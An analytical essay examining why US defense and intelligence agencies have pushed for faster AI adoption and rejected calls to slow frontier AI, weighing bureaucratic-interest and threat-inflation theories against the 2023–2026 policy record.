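# Why Defense and Intelligence Agencies Favor Faster AI

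## What do defense and intelligence agencies want from AI, and how fast?

U.S. defense and intelligence agencies have supported rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) for years. Under President Biden and then President Trump, senior officials rejected public appeals to slow the technology, usually because they feared falling behind a foreign rival, above all China. The appeals concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Some critics wanted companies to develop these models more slowly (a slowdown), and others wanted them to stop temporarily (a pause).

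### The agencies and their uses for AI

The biggest agency is the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. "The Pentagon" means its leadership and central offices. The armed services (the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force) belong to the department but have their own budgets and buy much of their own equipment. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), headed by Cameron Stanley, is responsible for spreading AI throughout the department. Soldier Systems Daily (2026) reported that the department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, but nearly all of the record uses the older name.

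On the intelligence side, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps defend government networks. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits spies abroad and writes analysis for the president. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) makes maps and interprets satellite images. The Director of National Intelligence leads these agencies as a group. Jay Clayton has held that post since August 2026, according to ODNI's *Leadership* page. The NSA and NGA are also part of the Defense Department. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), Clayton described responsibility for them as shared.

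These agencies want AI largely because they have more data than people can read. Imbordino, an NSA official whose directorate handles both collection and cyberdefense, told a conference that data volume "has always been a problem" and that AI could soon speed up analysis that now takes days or weeks (Defense One, 2026). The CIA has already used AI to generate an intelligence report and plans to give its analysts AI "coworkers" for basic tasks, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

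Project Maven, the military's best-known AI program, began with the same problem. It started in 2017 because analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, according to Stanley's (2026) *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee. Engineers trained software to flag objects of interest, and the program grew into the Maven Smart System, which commanders now use to choose and coordinate targets. Stanley credited it and a companion data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war with Iran, and with cutting targeting times "from days into seconds". He was asking Congress for support, and he gave no figures for mistaken strikes.

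### Three meanings of acceleration

"Acceleration" can mean adopting AI inside an agency, paying for its development, or opposing limits on frontier AI. An agency can want one of these without the others, but they are easy to confuse because the same officials often favor all three.

The NSA, for example, wants to adopt AI quickly but isn't fighting every limit on it. In August 2026 its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). At the same time, the NSA was helping to set up a federal program to test them. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can give the government a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are good enough at hacking to qualify. This limit is weak because companies can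 decline and Trump ruled out any mandatory licensing in the same order.

Government limits on AI can also take away tools that agencies already use. Earlier in the summer the administration forced the AI company Anthropic to pull back its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. NSA analysts had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in classified US networks, and The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?* reports that they lost access along with everyone else. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

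The Pentagon has funded AI development faster than it has put the models to use. In the summer of 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Fortune (2026) reported that by the following February, only Anthropic's models were running on classified networks. Stanley has since told Congress that the department wants to build computing centers of 100 megawatts or more, large enough to train its own big models on classified data. Even so, the Pentagon is a small investor in frontier AI. The four contracts total at most $800 million, while by Stanley's count the frontier labs raised over $120 billion in 2025.

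For more than two years, the Pentagon opposed limits on AI while adopting little of it. It publicly rejected a pause in May 2023. In December 2025 it still had just 80,000 AI users among some 3.5 million people, according to remarks by its technology chief, Emil Michael, reported by DefenseScoop (2026). Michael had reason to pick a low baseline because he was promoting the platform that came next, and the department had been running hundreds of older AI projects all along. In the meantime, the Council on Foreign Relations commentary *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* criticized the department for treating AI as a research project instead of putting it to work.

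Adoption then grew quickly. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website where staff can use commercial chatbots, and by June 2026 Michael put its users at 1.5 million. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop reporter Vincent that the Navy had made it the mandatory platform. In September, the site had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026).

### The record, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, technologists and academics including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, rejected the idea at an intelligence conference on May 24: "No. Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community" (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). He argued that a pause risked handing leadership in AI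 to China or Russia, and said the United States would use the technology more responsibly than they do.

The letter was about companies training the next generation of models, which the Pentagon was not doing. An agency could have kept adopting existing AI at full speed while the labs paused that training. Sherman treated training and adoption as one race, and later officials have mostly done the same.

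Biden set out a fuller position in October 2024 in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which urged agencies to adopt AI within limits. Agencies were to propose faster ways of buying AI, including from companies that don't usually sell to the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *White House Releases National Security Memorandum on AI*. The limits were in a companion framework, which banned some uses outright, marked others as "high-impact" and in need of extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). These rules restricted what agencies could do with AI but did not hold back the companies building it.

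Three days after taking office in January 2025, Trump ordered officials to end Biden's measures for regulating advanced AI. That July, the White House published a plan that described AI as a race, primarily with China. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, calls this a hands-off policy. The Pentagon followed with an AI Acceleration Strategy in January 2026. NSM-25 stayed in effect until June 5, 2026, when Trump replaced it with a new memorandum, NSPM-11.

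The text of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and get the most advanced frontier models to their staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** they should build on commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers, and develop their own where security or the mission requires it.
- **Assurance:** the systems must be reliable and controllable, and no company may be able to switch off, degrade or substantially change one without the government's knowledge and approval.
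- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads answer for lawful use, and agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

Most of the deadlines were 90 or 120 days. By early September the Pentagon had to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and other officials had to write a policy for governing AI in national security systems and a plan for getting agencies enough computing power. By early October agencies had to change their purchasing so they could get new models from several vendors quickly. Early October was also the deadline for standard methods for testing AI and for partnerships to help companies protect their models from theft.

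A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic helps explain the assurance pillar. Anthropic had refused to drop two contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its models for lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and the dispute went to court. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with waivers of up to a year. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to TNW's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). The Pentagon was dropping the first company to get its models onto classified networks because it wanted control over how it could use the models, which is hard to explain as a simple wish for speed.

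The question of a slowdown came back that same month, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Pentagon officials were unmoved. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told Politico that AI is a race the country cannot lose, according to *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), a report in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that the Pentagon is very good at assessing risks but had so far avoided doing so in this case. Michael had already dismissed a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030, attributing it to "fear of change" and similar anxieties. In June, however, he had called the weaponization of AI models concerning and said it was the companies' duty to prevent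 it, as Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*.

Stanley gave the shortest answer. On calls for a slowdown, Graham quotes the CDAO chief as saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

Stanley's phrase "unilateral disarmament" rules out only a slowdown by one country alone, not one that rivals undertake together. A mutual slowdown may not be entirely unrealistic. Some Chinese officials have privately discussed forms of arms control for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the former White House official Evan Medeiros told the paper that they seem more interested in this than in nuclear talks. The word "disarmament" is loaded, since it implies that frontier AI is already a weapon and that developing it more slowly means giving it up.

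Intelligence chiefs have talked more about competition with China than about a slowdown. The intelligence community's 2026 annual threat report calls AI a "defining technology" and China the most capable competitor, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in September that the contest with China is unlike anything the country has faced, MeriTalk reported. Sherman's "not the intelligence community" is still the plainest rejection of a slowdown on that community's behalf, though he spoke as a Pentagon official.

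White House National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued that falling behind in AI would matter because progress is exponential, so a country that loses its lead will find it much harder to catch up, according to CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. On this view, staying ahead also gives the United States time to secure computer systems before adversaries have equally good tools.

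### What changed between administrations

People who have read NSPM-11 closely disagree on how much it broke with earlier policy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a "decisive shift" from putting governance first to putting speed first. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz sees "more continuity than change", and the former NSA official Vinh Nguyen reads the memorandum as treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Klare thinks the administration has become more cautious.

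I think most of this comes down to what each of them is comparing it with.

Klare compares the memorandum, NSPM-11, with Trump's hands-off policy of 2025, and its many testing requirements do look careful by that standard. EPIC compares it with Biden's framework and finds the protections gone. EPIC has a point, because NSPM-11 bans unlawful surveillance but has no list of prohibited or high-impact uses like the one in Biden's framework. The governance policy and classified annex that Trump ordered along with the memorandum could restore some of those protections.

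Biden routed the testing of frontier models through a civilian body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, while Trump gave the NSA a central role in that testing. Trump also made it a matter of contract terms whether the company or the government sets the limits on military AI.

The refusal to slow down and the main reason for it stayed the same under both presidents, who each wanted agencies to buy AI faster. Defense One (2025) reported that Radha Plumb, who ran CDAO under Biden, was still calling for a "much faster iterative cycle" of testing and fielding in April 2025, after she had left office. However, Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) presents NSPM-11 as the White House hurrying the agencies along, so an official who praises speed may also be following orders.

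### Two explanations

There are two main explanations for why officials take this position. The incentive explanation is that they favor acceleration because their agency, budget, career or future employer gains from it, whether or not they are aware of this. A bigger threat justifies a bigger program, and the companies that sell AI to the government also hire former government employees. The strategic explanation is that officials have looked at what rivals are doing and believe, on the evidence, that acceleration makes the country safer. On this explanation, Sherman and Stanley gave the same answer three years apart, under different presidents, because they faced the same rival.

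## Do officials support what benefits their agency?

The incentive explanation applies an older theory to AI. Since the 1960s, political scientists and economists have argued that officials tend to favor whatever helps their own agency, often without realizing it. The theory has greatly influenced how universities teach foreign policy, but it did worse than its reputation suggests when researchers tested it on Cold War records.

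### Where you stand depends on where you sit

The best-known version of this idea came out of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Graham Allison (1968) compared three ways of explaining what the governments did. The first treats a government as a single person who picks the best way to reach a goal. The second treats it as a set of organizations following their routines. The third, which he called bureaucratic politics, treats policy as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs who see different sides of a problem. The outcome may be one that none of them wanted.

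One of Allison's examples is the search for the missiles. On October 4, officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles didn't take place until October 14. Part of the delay came from an argument between the CIA and the Air Force over whose pilots should fly. Each side had a reasonable argument for using its own pilots. The Defense Department thought that a pilot who might be shot down should be in uniform, while the CIA regarded the flight as an intelligence operation.

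Allison summarized the idea as "where you stand depends on where you sit". He thought it applied best to budgets and weapons purchases, and he cited a 1949 fight over the Air Force's B-36 bomber. The Air Force secretary testified that a B-36 with an atomic bomb could destroy distant targets that armies might take years to reach. A Navy admiral called the plane a bad gamble. Allison argued that neither view surprised anyone who knew the two officials' jobs. He was more careful about applying the idea to other subjects, because people also bring their own convictions, friendships and old commitments to a job.

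Officials can support what benefits their agency without being cynical. In *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (1994), Edward Rhodes quotes a passage from Allison's later book in which career officials come to believe that their organization's health is "vital to the national interest". Someone who has spent twenty years at the NSA, for example, may honestly believe that what is good for the NSA is good for the country. If Allison is right, an official's sincerity is poor evidence against the incentive explanation.

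In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, described what makes up an agency's "health." The most important part is what he called the agency's essence, which is its dominant group's view of its main job and the equipment and people it needs. In the Air Force of his day, the dominant group was the pilots, and the essence was flying combat aircraft. Agencies fight hardest for their essence. They care much less about other jobs, and may try to get rid of a new one that competes with their main job for money or talent.

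Halperin also thought that agencies protect their autonomy, budgets and staff morale. Autonomy can matter more than money, so an agency may prefer a smaller budget that it controls to a larger one with conditions attached. Career staff want to believe that their work is important and leads to promotion, and a leader who neglects their morale soon has trouble getting anything done.

So Halperin's theory doesn't predict that agencies always want more. In *Soldiers, Civilians, and Multilateral Humanitarian Intervention*, Recchia finds that top US generals have consistently been skeptical of humanitarian interventions and tended to stress the costs. Such operations would give the military more to do, but they are far from what most officers see as its purpose.

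### The budget-maximizing bureau

In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, the economist William Niskanen complained that economics had no theory of the "maximizing bureaucrat". He was working at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that serves the Pentagon. In his model, the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget from a sponsor, such as Congress, that pays for what the bureau produces.

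Suppose Congress values Q units of some service at 100Q − 0.5Q². The first unit is worth about 100, and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. Every unit costs the bureau 40 to produce. Congress should keep buying until the next unit is worth less than 40, which happens after 60 units. Those 60 units are worth 4,200 and cost 2,400, so Congress has a net gain of 1,800.

The bureau would rather supply 100 units, because the total value to Congress peaks there, at 5,000, which is the most Congress would ever pay. The bureau therefore offers 100 units for 5,000, take it or leave it. The last 40 units cost 1,600 to produce and are worth only 800 to Congress. Congress ends up no better off than if the bureau didn't exist, and the bureau has 1,000 more than it needs to do the work.

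Congress would prefer 60 units for 2,400, but it doesn't know that this is possible because only the bureau knows what its work costs. In Friedman's account of the model, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the bureau exaggerates the cost of producing any smaller amount. In this example it would have to say that 60 units cost at least 4,200, or 70 each. The whole result depends on what Miller and Moe call the bureau's effective monopoly over information about true costs. If Congress knew that a unit cost 40, it would order 60 and pay 2,400.

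The result also depends on the all-or-nothing offer. Conybeare points out in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that it holds only if the bureau can practice perfect price discrimination, which means charging the sponsor the most it would pay for each unit. If the bureau instead had to set one price per unit and let Congress choose how many to buy, the largest budget it could get in the example would be 2,500, from selling 50 units at 50 each. The same budget-seeking bureau would then produce ten units too few.

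Congress can bluff too. According to *The sponsor strikes back*, a sponsor can do better by understating how much it values the service, or by publicly committing to a lower figure. If Congress convinced the bureau that the first unit was worth only 70, the bureau could not cover its costs beyond 60 units, and Congress would get the efficient amount at cost. Congress would need a fair idea of the true cost to know how far to bluff. The paper also considers a sponsor with its own reasons to want large programs, which is a realistic worry in defense, where members of Congress often want the spending in their own districts.

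Niskanen's assumption that agencies can hide their true costs from legislators fits AI poorly. The Pentagon buys most of its frontier AI from companies that sell similar products to other customers. The maximum values of its four big 2025 contracts are public, and several companies compete for the work. Congress can also compare the Pentagon's planned computing centers with commercial ones, although secure facilities cost more and their details may be classified. In many cases, the companies probably know more about the true costs than the Pentagon does.

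Congress has a harder time judging the AI's value than its price. When Stanley told a House subcommittee how much AI had sped up targeting, the members couldn't easily check how much the speed had helped or how often the targets were wrong. The agency knows much more about this than Congress does, and it can exploit that advantage even if everyone knows the price.

Suppose the agency persuades Congress that the first unit is worth 120 instead of 100. Congress knows that units cost 40, so it orders 80 of them. They cost 3,200 and are really worth 4,800, so Congress comes out 1,600 ahead instead of 1,800. The agency still ends up a third larger than it should be, but the waste is far smaller than in Niskanen's version. An agency can also make its product look more valuable by overstating the threat the product is meant to meet.

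### Who gets the last word?

Presidents appoint the people at the top of these agencies and can fire them. This was the central point of Stephen Krasner's 1972 attack on Allison. *Informing the Leader* (Schub 2022) quotes Krasner's argument that the most important channel for getting anything done in Washington is "the President's ear", and that the president largely decides "who whispers in it". If a president picks advisers who already agree with him, we can learn little about their agencies from the advisers' agreement with each other.

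Allison could predict the Navy's position in the B-36 fight, but the outcome supports Krasner because the president decided how long the Navy's chief kept his job. President Truman removed Admiral Louis Denfeld, the Navy's top officer, after Denfeld's testimony departed from the position of his civilian superiors, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Revolt of the Admirals*.

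In 1963 John F. Kennedy overruled his military and agreed with the Soviet Union to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. This test ban is a closer parallel to an AI slowdown. Defense One (2013) argues that both the treaty and the peaceful end of the missile crisis depended on his ability to "rein in and sidestep his own military chiefs". The chiefs resisted, as Allison would expect, but the treaty went ahead, so a president who really wants a mutual limit on a military technology can get one.

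Robert Art, another early critic, was more willing to say when agencies win. In passages that Rhodes quotes, Art expects bureaucrats to get their way on "institutional bread and butter issues", as long as neither the president nor important members of Congress care much about them. He also thinks lower-level officials will predictably take whatever position serves their institution's long-term interests. Their success depends on their allies in Congress, whether their bosses will fight for them and how determined the president is.

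Art's version separates the claim that an official's job predicts what he will argue for from the claim that it predicts what the government will do. The first can be true even if the second is false.

The theory is also vague. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they "require substantial reformulation". They complained, as Rhodes does, that Allison never makes it entirely clear whether his bargaining officials are rational, which makes it hard to work out what those officials should do. Allison and a co-author revised the book in 1999, but Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thought that some of the conceptual problems remained.

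This vagueness is a problem because agencies have many interests. Hillary Clinton often took hawkish positions as secretary of state, although the simple version of the theory predicts that diplomats will prefer diplomacy. Two scholars explained this by pointing to competing interests inside the State Department. Schub objects that if researchers can pick the relevant interest after seeing what the official did, nothing could prove the theory wrong. The same problem arises with AI, because someone could describe almost any position on it as good for the Pentagon.

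### Testing the theory on the Navy

Rhodes set up a test that the theory should have passed easily. The US Navy has three main communities of officers, who fly aircraft, sail surface ships or serve on submarines. They compete for money and promotions, and people in the Navy call them "unions". The chief of naval operations, the Navy's top officer, comes from one of them and has had great power over what the Navy buys. Presidents mostly left those decisions to him. Rhodes reports that documents in Lyndon Johnson's presidential library contain no sign that Johnson ever considered what the overall fleet should look like.

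Rhodes tested whether the Navy buys more aircraft when an aviator is in charge, as it should if jobs and loyalties drive policy. Allowing for wars and long-term trends, he found that the chief's background did not predict the share of procurement money spent on aircraft in fiscal years 1956 to 1988. The only statistically significant result was a slow decline in that share over the whole period.

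Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer who became Chief of Naval Operations in 1970, makes a good individual case because he wrote in his memoirs that he had corrected an overemphasis on aviation under the three chiefs before him. But the budgets don't show this correction, since aircraft received an average of 34.5% of procurement money under Zumwalt and 35.5% under those three chiefs, a difference well within normal variation. Aircraft's share was slightly higher under Zumwalt than under his immediate predecessor, when it was 31.6%.

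Rhodes found much the same for the tonnage of new ships and for the makeup of the fleet. The one odd result was that the Navy built fewer surface warships when a submariner was chief, but it did not build more submarines, and submariners had held the job only near the end of the period. Rhodes could predict the fleet better from broad ideas about what naval war would look like, especially those of the nineteenth-century strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, than from the chiefs' interests.

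Rhodes's results are strong evidence against a simple version of the theory, but they cover a narrow question. The period included a limited number of chiefs, and civilian leaders sometimes chose a chief partly because of his union. More importantly, Rhodes compared groups inside the Navy, so his results don't show whether the Navy as a whole pushes for a bigger Navy.

*Riding Waves or Making Waves?* gives the theory more support. It broke down US defense spending from 1981 to 1993 by service and type of weapon, and found that weapon budgets rose as the services diversified their programs. Starting more programs seems to have helped a service get more money. This is consistent with Rhodes, since all the Navy's unions could benefit from a larger Navy budget even if none of them could capture it.

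### Do soldiers give more warlike advice?

The other tests look at what officials argued for, whether or not they won. Richard Betts, in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises*, examined twenty decisions about whether to intervene abroad and ten about whether to escalate, including Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam. If soldiers favored whatever gave soldiers more to do, the generals should have been more hawkish than the civilians. Betts concluded, as quoted in Zenko's *Op-Ed Militarism*, that the evidence does not support the picture of "a belligerent chorus of generals and admirals intimidating a pacific civilian establishment". Robert Gates, who ran the CIA and later the Pentagon, wrote that "the biggest doves in Washington wear uniforms", an impression he formed over more than twenty years of White House meetings.

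Betts's finding weakens the incentive explanation less than it first appears to. In *Militarism*, Van Evera (2001) accepts that US officers have been no more hawkish than civilians since 1945, and thinks they have become more dovish since 1972. He argues that war is often bad for armies as organizations, and quotes a Russian imperial officer who complained that it spoils them. On his account, militaries try to persuade civilians to buy force, not to use it. The AI debate is largely about what to buy and build, so generals' caution about war may not carry over to it.

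American officers may also be unusual. In *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, Sechser (2004) compared countries and found that military governments were significantly more likely than civilian ones to start armed conflicts. He suggests that militaries without civilian oversight may not share American officers' caution. This fits Krasner's view that the people in charge can keep an agency's preferences in check.

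In the most thorough recent test, Schub collected 5,404 statements that presidents and their advisers made in private meetings and memos during 61 Cold War crises, from Eisenhower to Carter. He compared only the civilian leaders of the Defense and State Departments. Defense officials took the more aggressive position in 18 crises, State officials did in 15, and there was no real difference in the other 28. The gap between 18 and 15 could easily be chance (p = 0.61).

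Individuals also switched sides. In 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird approved of bombing Cambodia, while Secretary of State William Rogers opposed it. Three years later, Laird opposed using B-52 bombers on industrial sites around Hanoi and Haiphong, while Rogers was willing to accept their use. Schub suspects that personal outlook and what each man had learned on the job mattered more than which department he was defending.

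Advisers' jobs did affect what they talked about. State Department officials spent more time on the enemy's politics, such as its leaders' resolve and its internal divisions, while Pentagon officials talked more about forces and weapons. State officials also sounded less certain, which Schub thinks is mainly because politics is harder to observe than tanks and missiles. He argues that what officials know depends on which agency they work for.

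This suggests a possible explanation for the agencies' position on AI that falls between the other two. Pentagon officials probably know a good deal about China's chips, models and weapons, and less about whether Chinese leaders would keep to a mutual slowdown. If Schub's pattern holds, they would also sound more confident than diplomats. They could then sincerely reject a slowdown, without thinking about their budgets, because their work exposed them to only part of the evidence.

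Schub cautions that his results may not apply outside crises. In a crisis, the president pays close attention and can punish an adviser who shades the truth. At other times, Schub thinks, officials may still support what benefits their agency, because leaders watch less closely and the rewards to the agency may be clearer. Most decisions about buying AI are made outside crises. Whether to slow frontier AI is a bigger question that presidents have taken up themselves, so agency interest should explain how agencies adopt AI better than it explains why they oppose limits on it.

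### What the theory predicts for AI

Halperin's version gives the most specific predictions, because different agencies have different things to protect. Since the theory can easily explain anything in hindsight, it helps to state these predictions before looking at the detailed record.

| Agency | Should push for | Should resist |
|---|---|---|
| CDAO | AI throughout the department, on platforms it runs | Separate systems that bypass it |
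| NSA | Access to every frontier model and a role in testing them | Handing that role to a civilian agency |
| CIA | Tools that help its analysts and case officers | Tools that replace spies or analysts' judgment |
| NGA | AI that reads satellite images under its control | Other agencies doing the same work without it |
| Armed services | AI that makes existing ships, aircraft and units more effective | AI that makes them unnecessary |
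| Testing and legal offices | Time and staff for reviews | Deadlines that cut reviews short |

If officials support what benefits their agency, CDAO should be the most consistent supporter of faster adoption, since it exists to spread AI. The armed services should be much more selective. The NSA should support some limits on frontier AI, as long as it administers those limits. A testing program may delay a model's release, but it also gives the agency influence and early access.

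Halperin's point about autonomy also fits the Pentagon's decision to drop Anthropic rather than accept its conditions. But a commander who cared only about winning a war might make the same choice, because he would not want a company to be able to refuse him during it. The case is therefore weak evidence of which motive was stronger.

The theory predicts less about a slowdown. A pause at private labs would delay the better models that agencies hope to buy, but it would not directly cut any agency's budget or take away its mission. The delay should bother the NSA, which wants the best available tools for finding software flaws, more than an office that still hasn't put last year's models to use. The State Department should be more open to a mutual slowdown than the Pentagon, because State's diplomats would negotiate it.

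If agencies with such different stakes all reject a slowdown equally firmly, a shared belief about China or an order from the president would probably explain it better than their separate interests.

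## Why might security agencies overstate threats?

The agencies' shared belief about China may be exaggerated. Many scholars of American defense politics think that officials often overstate foreign dangers, though they disagree about why. Officials overstated many threats during the Cold War, but they also badly underestimated some.

### What counts as threat inflation

The standard definition of threat inflation comes from the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, quoted in a Cato Institute history of the subject. They define it as an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". A claim that goes further than the evidence supports meets this definition even if the speaker believes it.

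Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, uses the term "threat inflation" only for people who knowingly exaggerate. The political scientist Benjamin Friedman disagrees, writing in a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most US military interventions, that inflation "need not involve lying". His example is someone who warns beginners on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches and tells them about skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The warning is misleading even though the facts in it are true. Friedman's wider meaning is more useful for judging agencies, because outsiders can compare a claim with the evidence but can rarely find out what an official privately thought.

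Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance that China will field a new AI weapon within five years. An analyst who misreads the evidence and reports 40% has made an honest error. A planner who prepares for the weapon but tells everyone the chance is 10% is planning for the worst case. An official who repeats the 10% figure in every speech because nobody is paying attention is emphasizing a real threat. But an official who tells Congress only that China "could have this weapon within five years," without giving the probability, is inflating the threat.

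Friedman admits that it is hard to tell a prudent warning from an inflated one, especially when the speaker's job is to warn.

### Threats that suit the agency

Friedman's own explanation starts with taxpayers, who share the cost of a large military, so few of them have a reason to find out whether a particular threat is real. The gains go to a much smaller group of agencies, companies and congressional districts. Threats are also hard to check, since hardly anyone outside government can count foreign missiles. The public therefore gets most of its information about threats from people who benefit when the public is afraid.

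The Cato history describes a 1948 cable in which General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Berlin, warned Washington that war could come with "dramatic suddenness". Nothing the Soviets were doing at the time pointed to war, and Clay admitted years later that his superiors had asked him for the cable.

Like Halperin, Friedman expects agencies to protect their main job, so they promote threats that fit it and tend to neglect others. The Coast Guard might hesitate to promote the terrorist threat if fighting terrorism meant giving up harbor patrols. He also expects fears to outlast the dangers that caused them, because the agencies remain after the dangers pass. Colin Powell, the top US military officer when the Cold War ended, later said "We lost our best enemy," recalling the Soviet collapse as a problem.

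Rivalry between agencies can limit the exaggeration. If the Army overstates a threat to get money for more soldiers, the Air Force has a reason to correct it. In a similar case in June 1961, US agencies disagreed about how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had ready to launch. Air Force intelligence estimated about 120. The Army and Navy, which stood to lose money to the Air Force's missiles, correctly estimated no more than a few.

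Friedman expects the CIA to be more accurate than the military services, since accuracy is its mission. But he also expects the CIA to drift toward the services' view, partly because it works for presidents who listen to the military.

### Does power make people feel threatened?

Apart from budgets, a sense of power may also lead officials to overstate threats. Psychologists have found that people who feel powerful rely more on gut feeling and pay less attention to information about others. A political scientist tested whether the same happens when people think about their country's power.

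In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbor would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. All of them read that the neighbor had a 10% chance of eventually attacking with its nuclear weapons. Some read that their own country was much more powerful and that a strike on the neighbor's nuclear sites had a 90% chance of working. The rest read that the two countries were about equal and that a strike had a 10% chance of working. Those told their country was more powerful rated the threat about 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale, even though they faced the same danger and could probably remove it.

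In May 2024 the researcher ran a longer version with 1,434 American adults and added a group whose country was much weaker than its neighbor. Compared with that group, people leading the powerful country rated the neighbor's intentions 0.24 points more aggressive on a seven-point scale and were 1.21 points more willing to attack on a ten-point scale. The difference in willingness to attack is less surprising than it looks, because the powerful group thought a strike would probably succeed, while the weak group thought it had a 5% chance.

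These effects on perceived threat are small, and the participants were volunteers imagining a crisis. Two other tests drew on people closer to power. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russia had grown stronger were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threatening. The researcher also statistically analyzed 300 volumes of Cold War documents on US foreign policy, about 142 million words. Language about Soviet, Chinese and Viet Cong threats was more closely associated with language about American strength than with language about American weakness. That could partly be because memos about Soviet missiles usually mention American ones too.

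If the effect is real and carries over to AI, officials might feel more threatened by China as the American lead grows.

### Asymmetric blame

Officials may have a reason to overstate threats even if they have good judgment and no budget to protect, because people tend to punish them more for missing a real threat than for warning of a false one.

Suppose an official thinks that a threat has probability p of being real. If she stays quiet and it is real, she pays a cost M, in blame or a lost job. If she warns and it is false, she pays F. On average, staying quiet costs her pM and warning costs her (1 − p)F. Warning is the better choice for her when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which works out to:

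p > F / (F + M)

If missing a threat and raising a false alarm are equally bad for an analyst, she should warn when the threat is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad for her as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

If an official warns about 100 possible threats, each with a 20% chance of being real, about 80 of the warnings will turn out to be wrong, even if she judged every probability correctly. So a long list of false alarms doesn't by itself show that officials deceived anyone or reasoned badly.

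A low threshold for warning may also be right for the country. If missing an attack would do the country nine times as much damage as preparing for one that never comes, a warning is justified once the chance of an attack reaches 10%. For a surprise nuclear attack, the ratio might be 99 to 1, which would lower the threshold to 1%.

The problem arises when a mistake harms a security official and the country by different amounts. Suppose a false alarm does her 1 unit of harm, since people will soon forget it, but does the country 5 because it starts an arms race. Missing a real threat does 9 units of harm to each. She will warn whenever the probability of a real threat is above 10%, while the country would be better off if she waited until it reached about 36%.

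The rule also covers only whether to warn. It doesn't justify describing a 10% chance as a near certainty, though she may be tempted to do that if she expects Congress to ignore a threat that probably isn't real.

The evidence that blame works this way is mostly anecdotal. Rosenberg describes how President Truman played up communism as a global threat in 1947 to get money for Greece and Turkey. Republicans then used his argument to attack him for not doing more in China, and blamed him when the communists won there in 1949. The memory of "who lost China?" still weighed on Lyndon Johnson when he decided to keep fighting in Vietnam.

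Rosenberg also gives a counterexample. In a 2012 debate, President Obama mocked Mitt Romney for calling Russia the biggest geopolitical threat to the United States, and overestimating that threat hurt Romney politically. But this was largely because he seemed to be underestimating terrorism, which most people then considered a greater threat.

### The record in both directions

If officials always inflated threats, their errors would all point the same way. They don't.

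| Case | Estimate or warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
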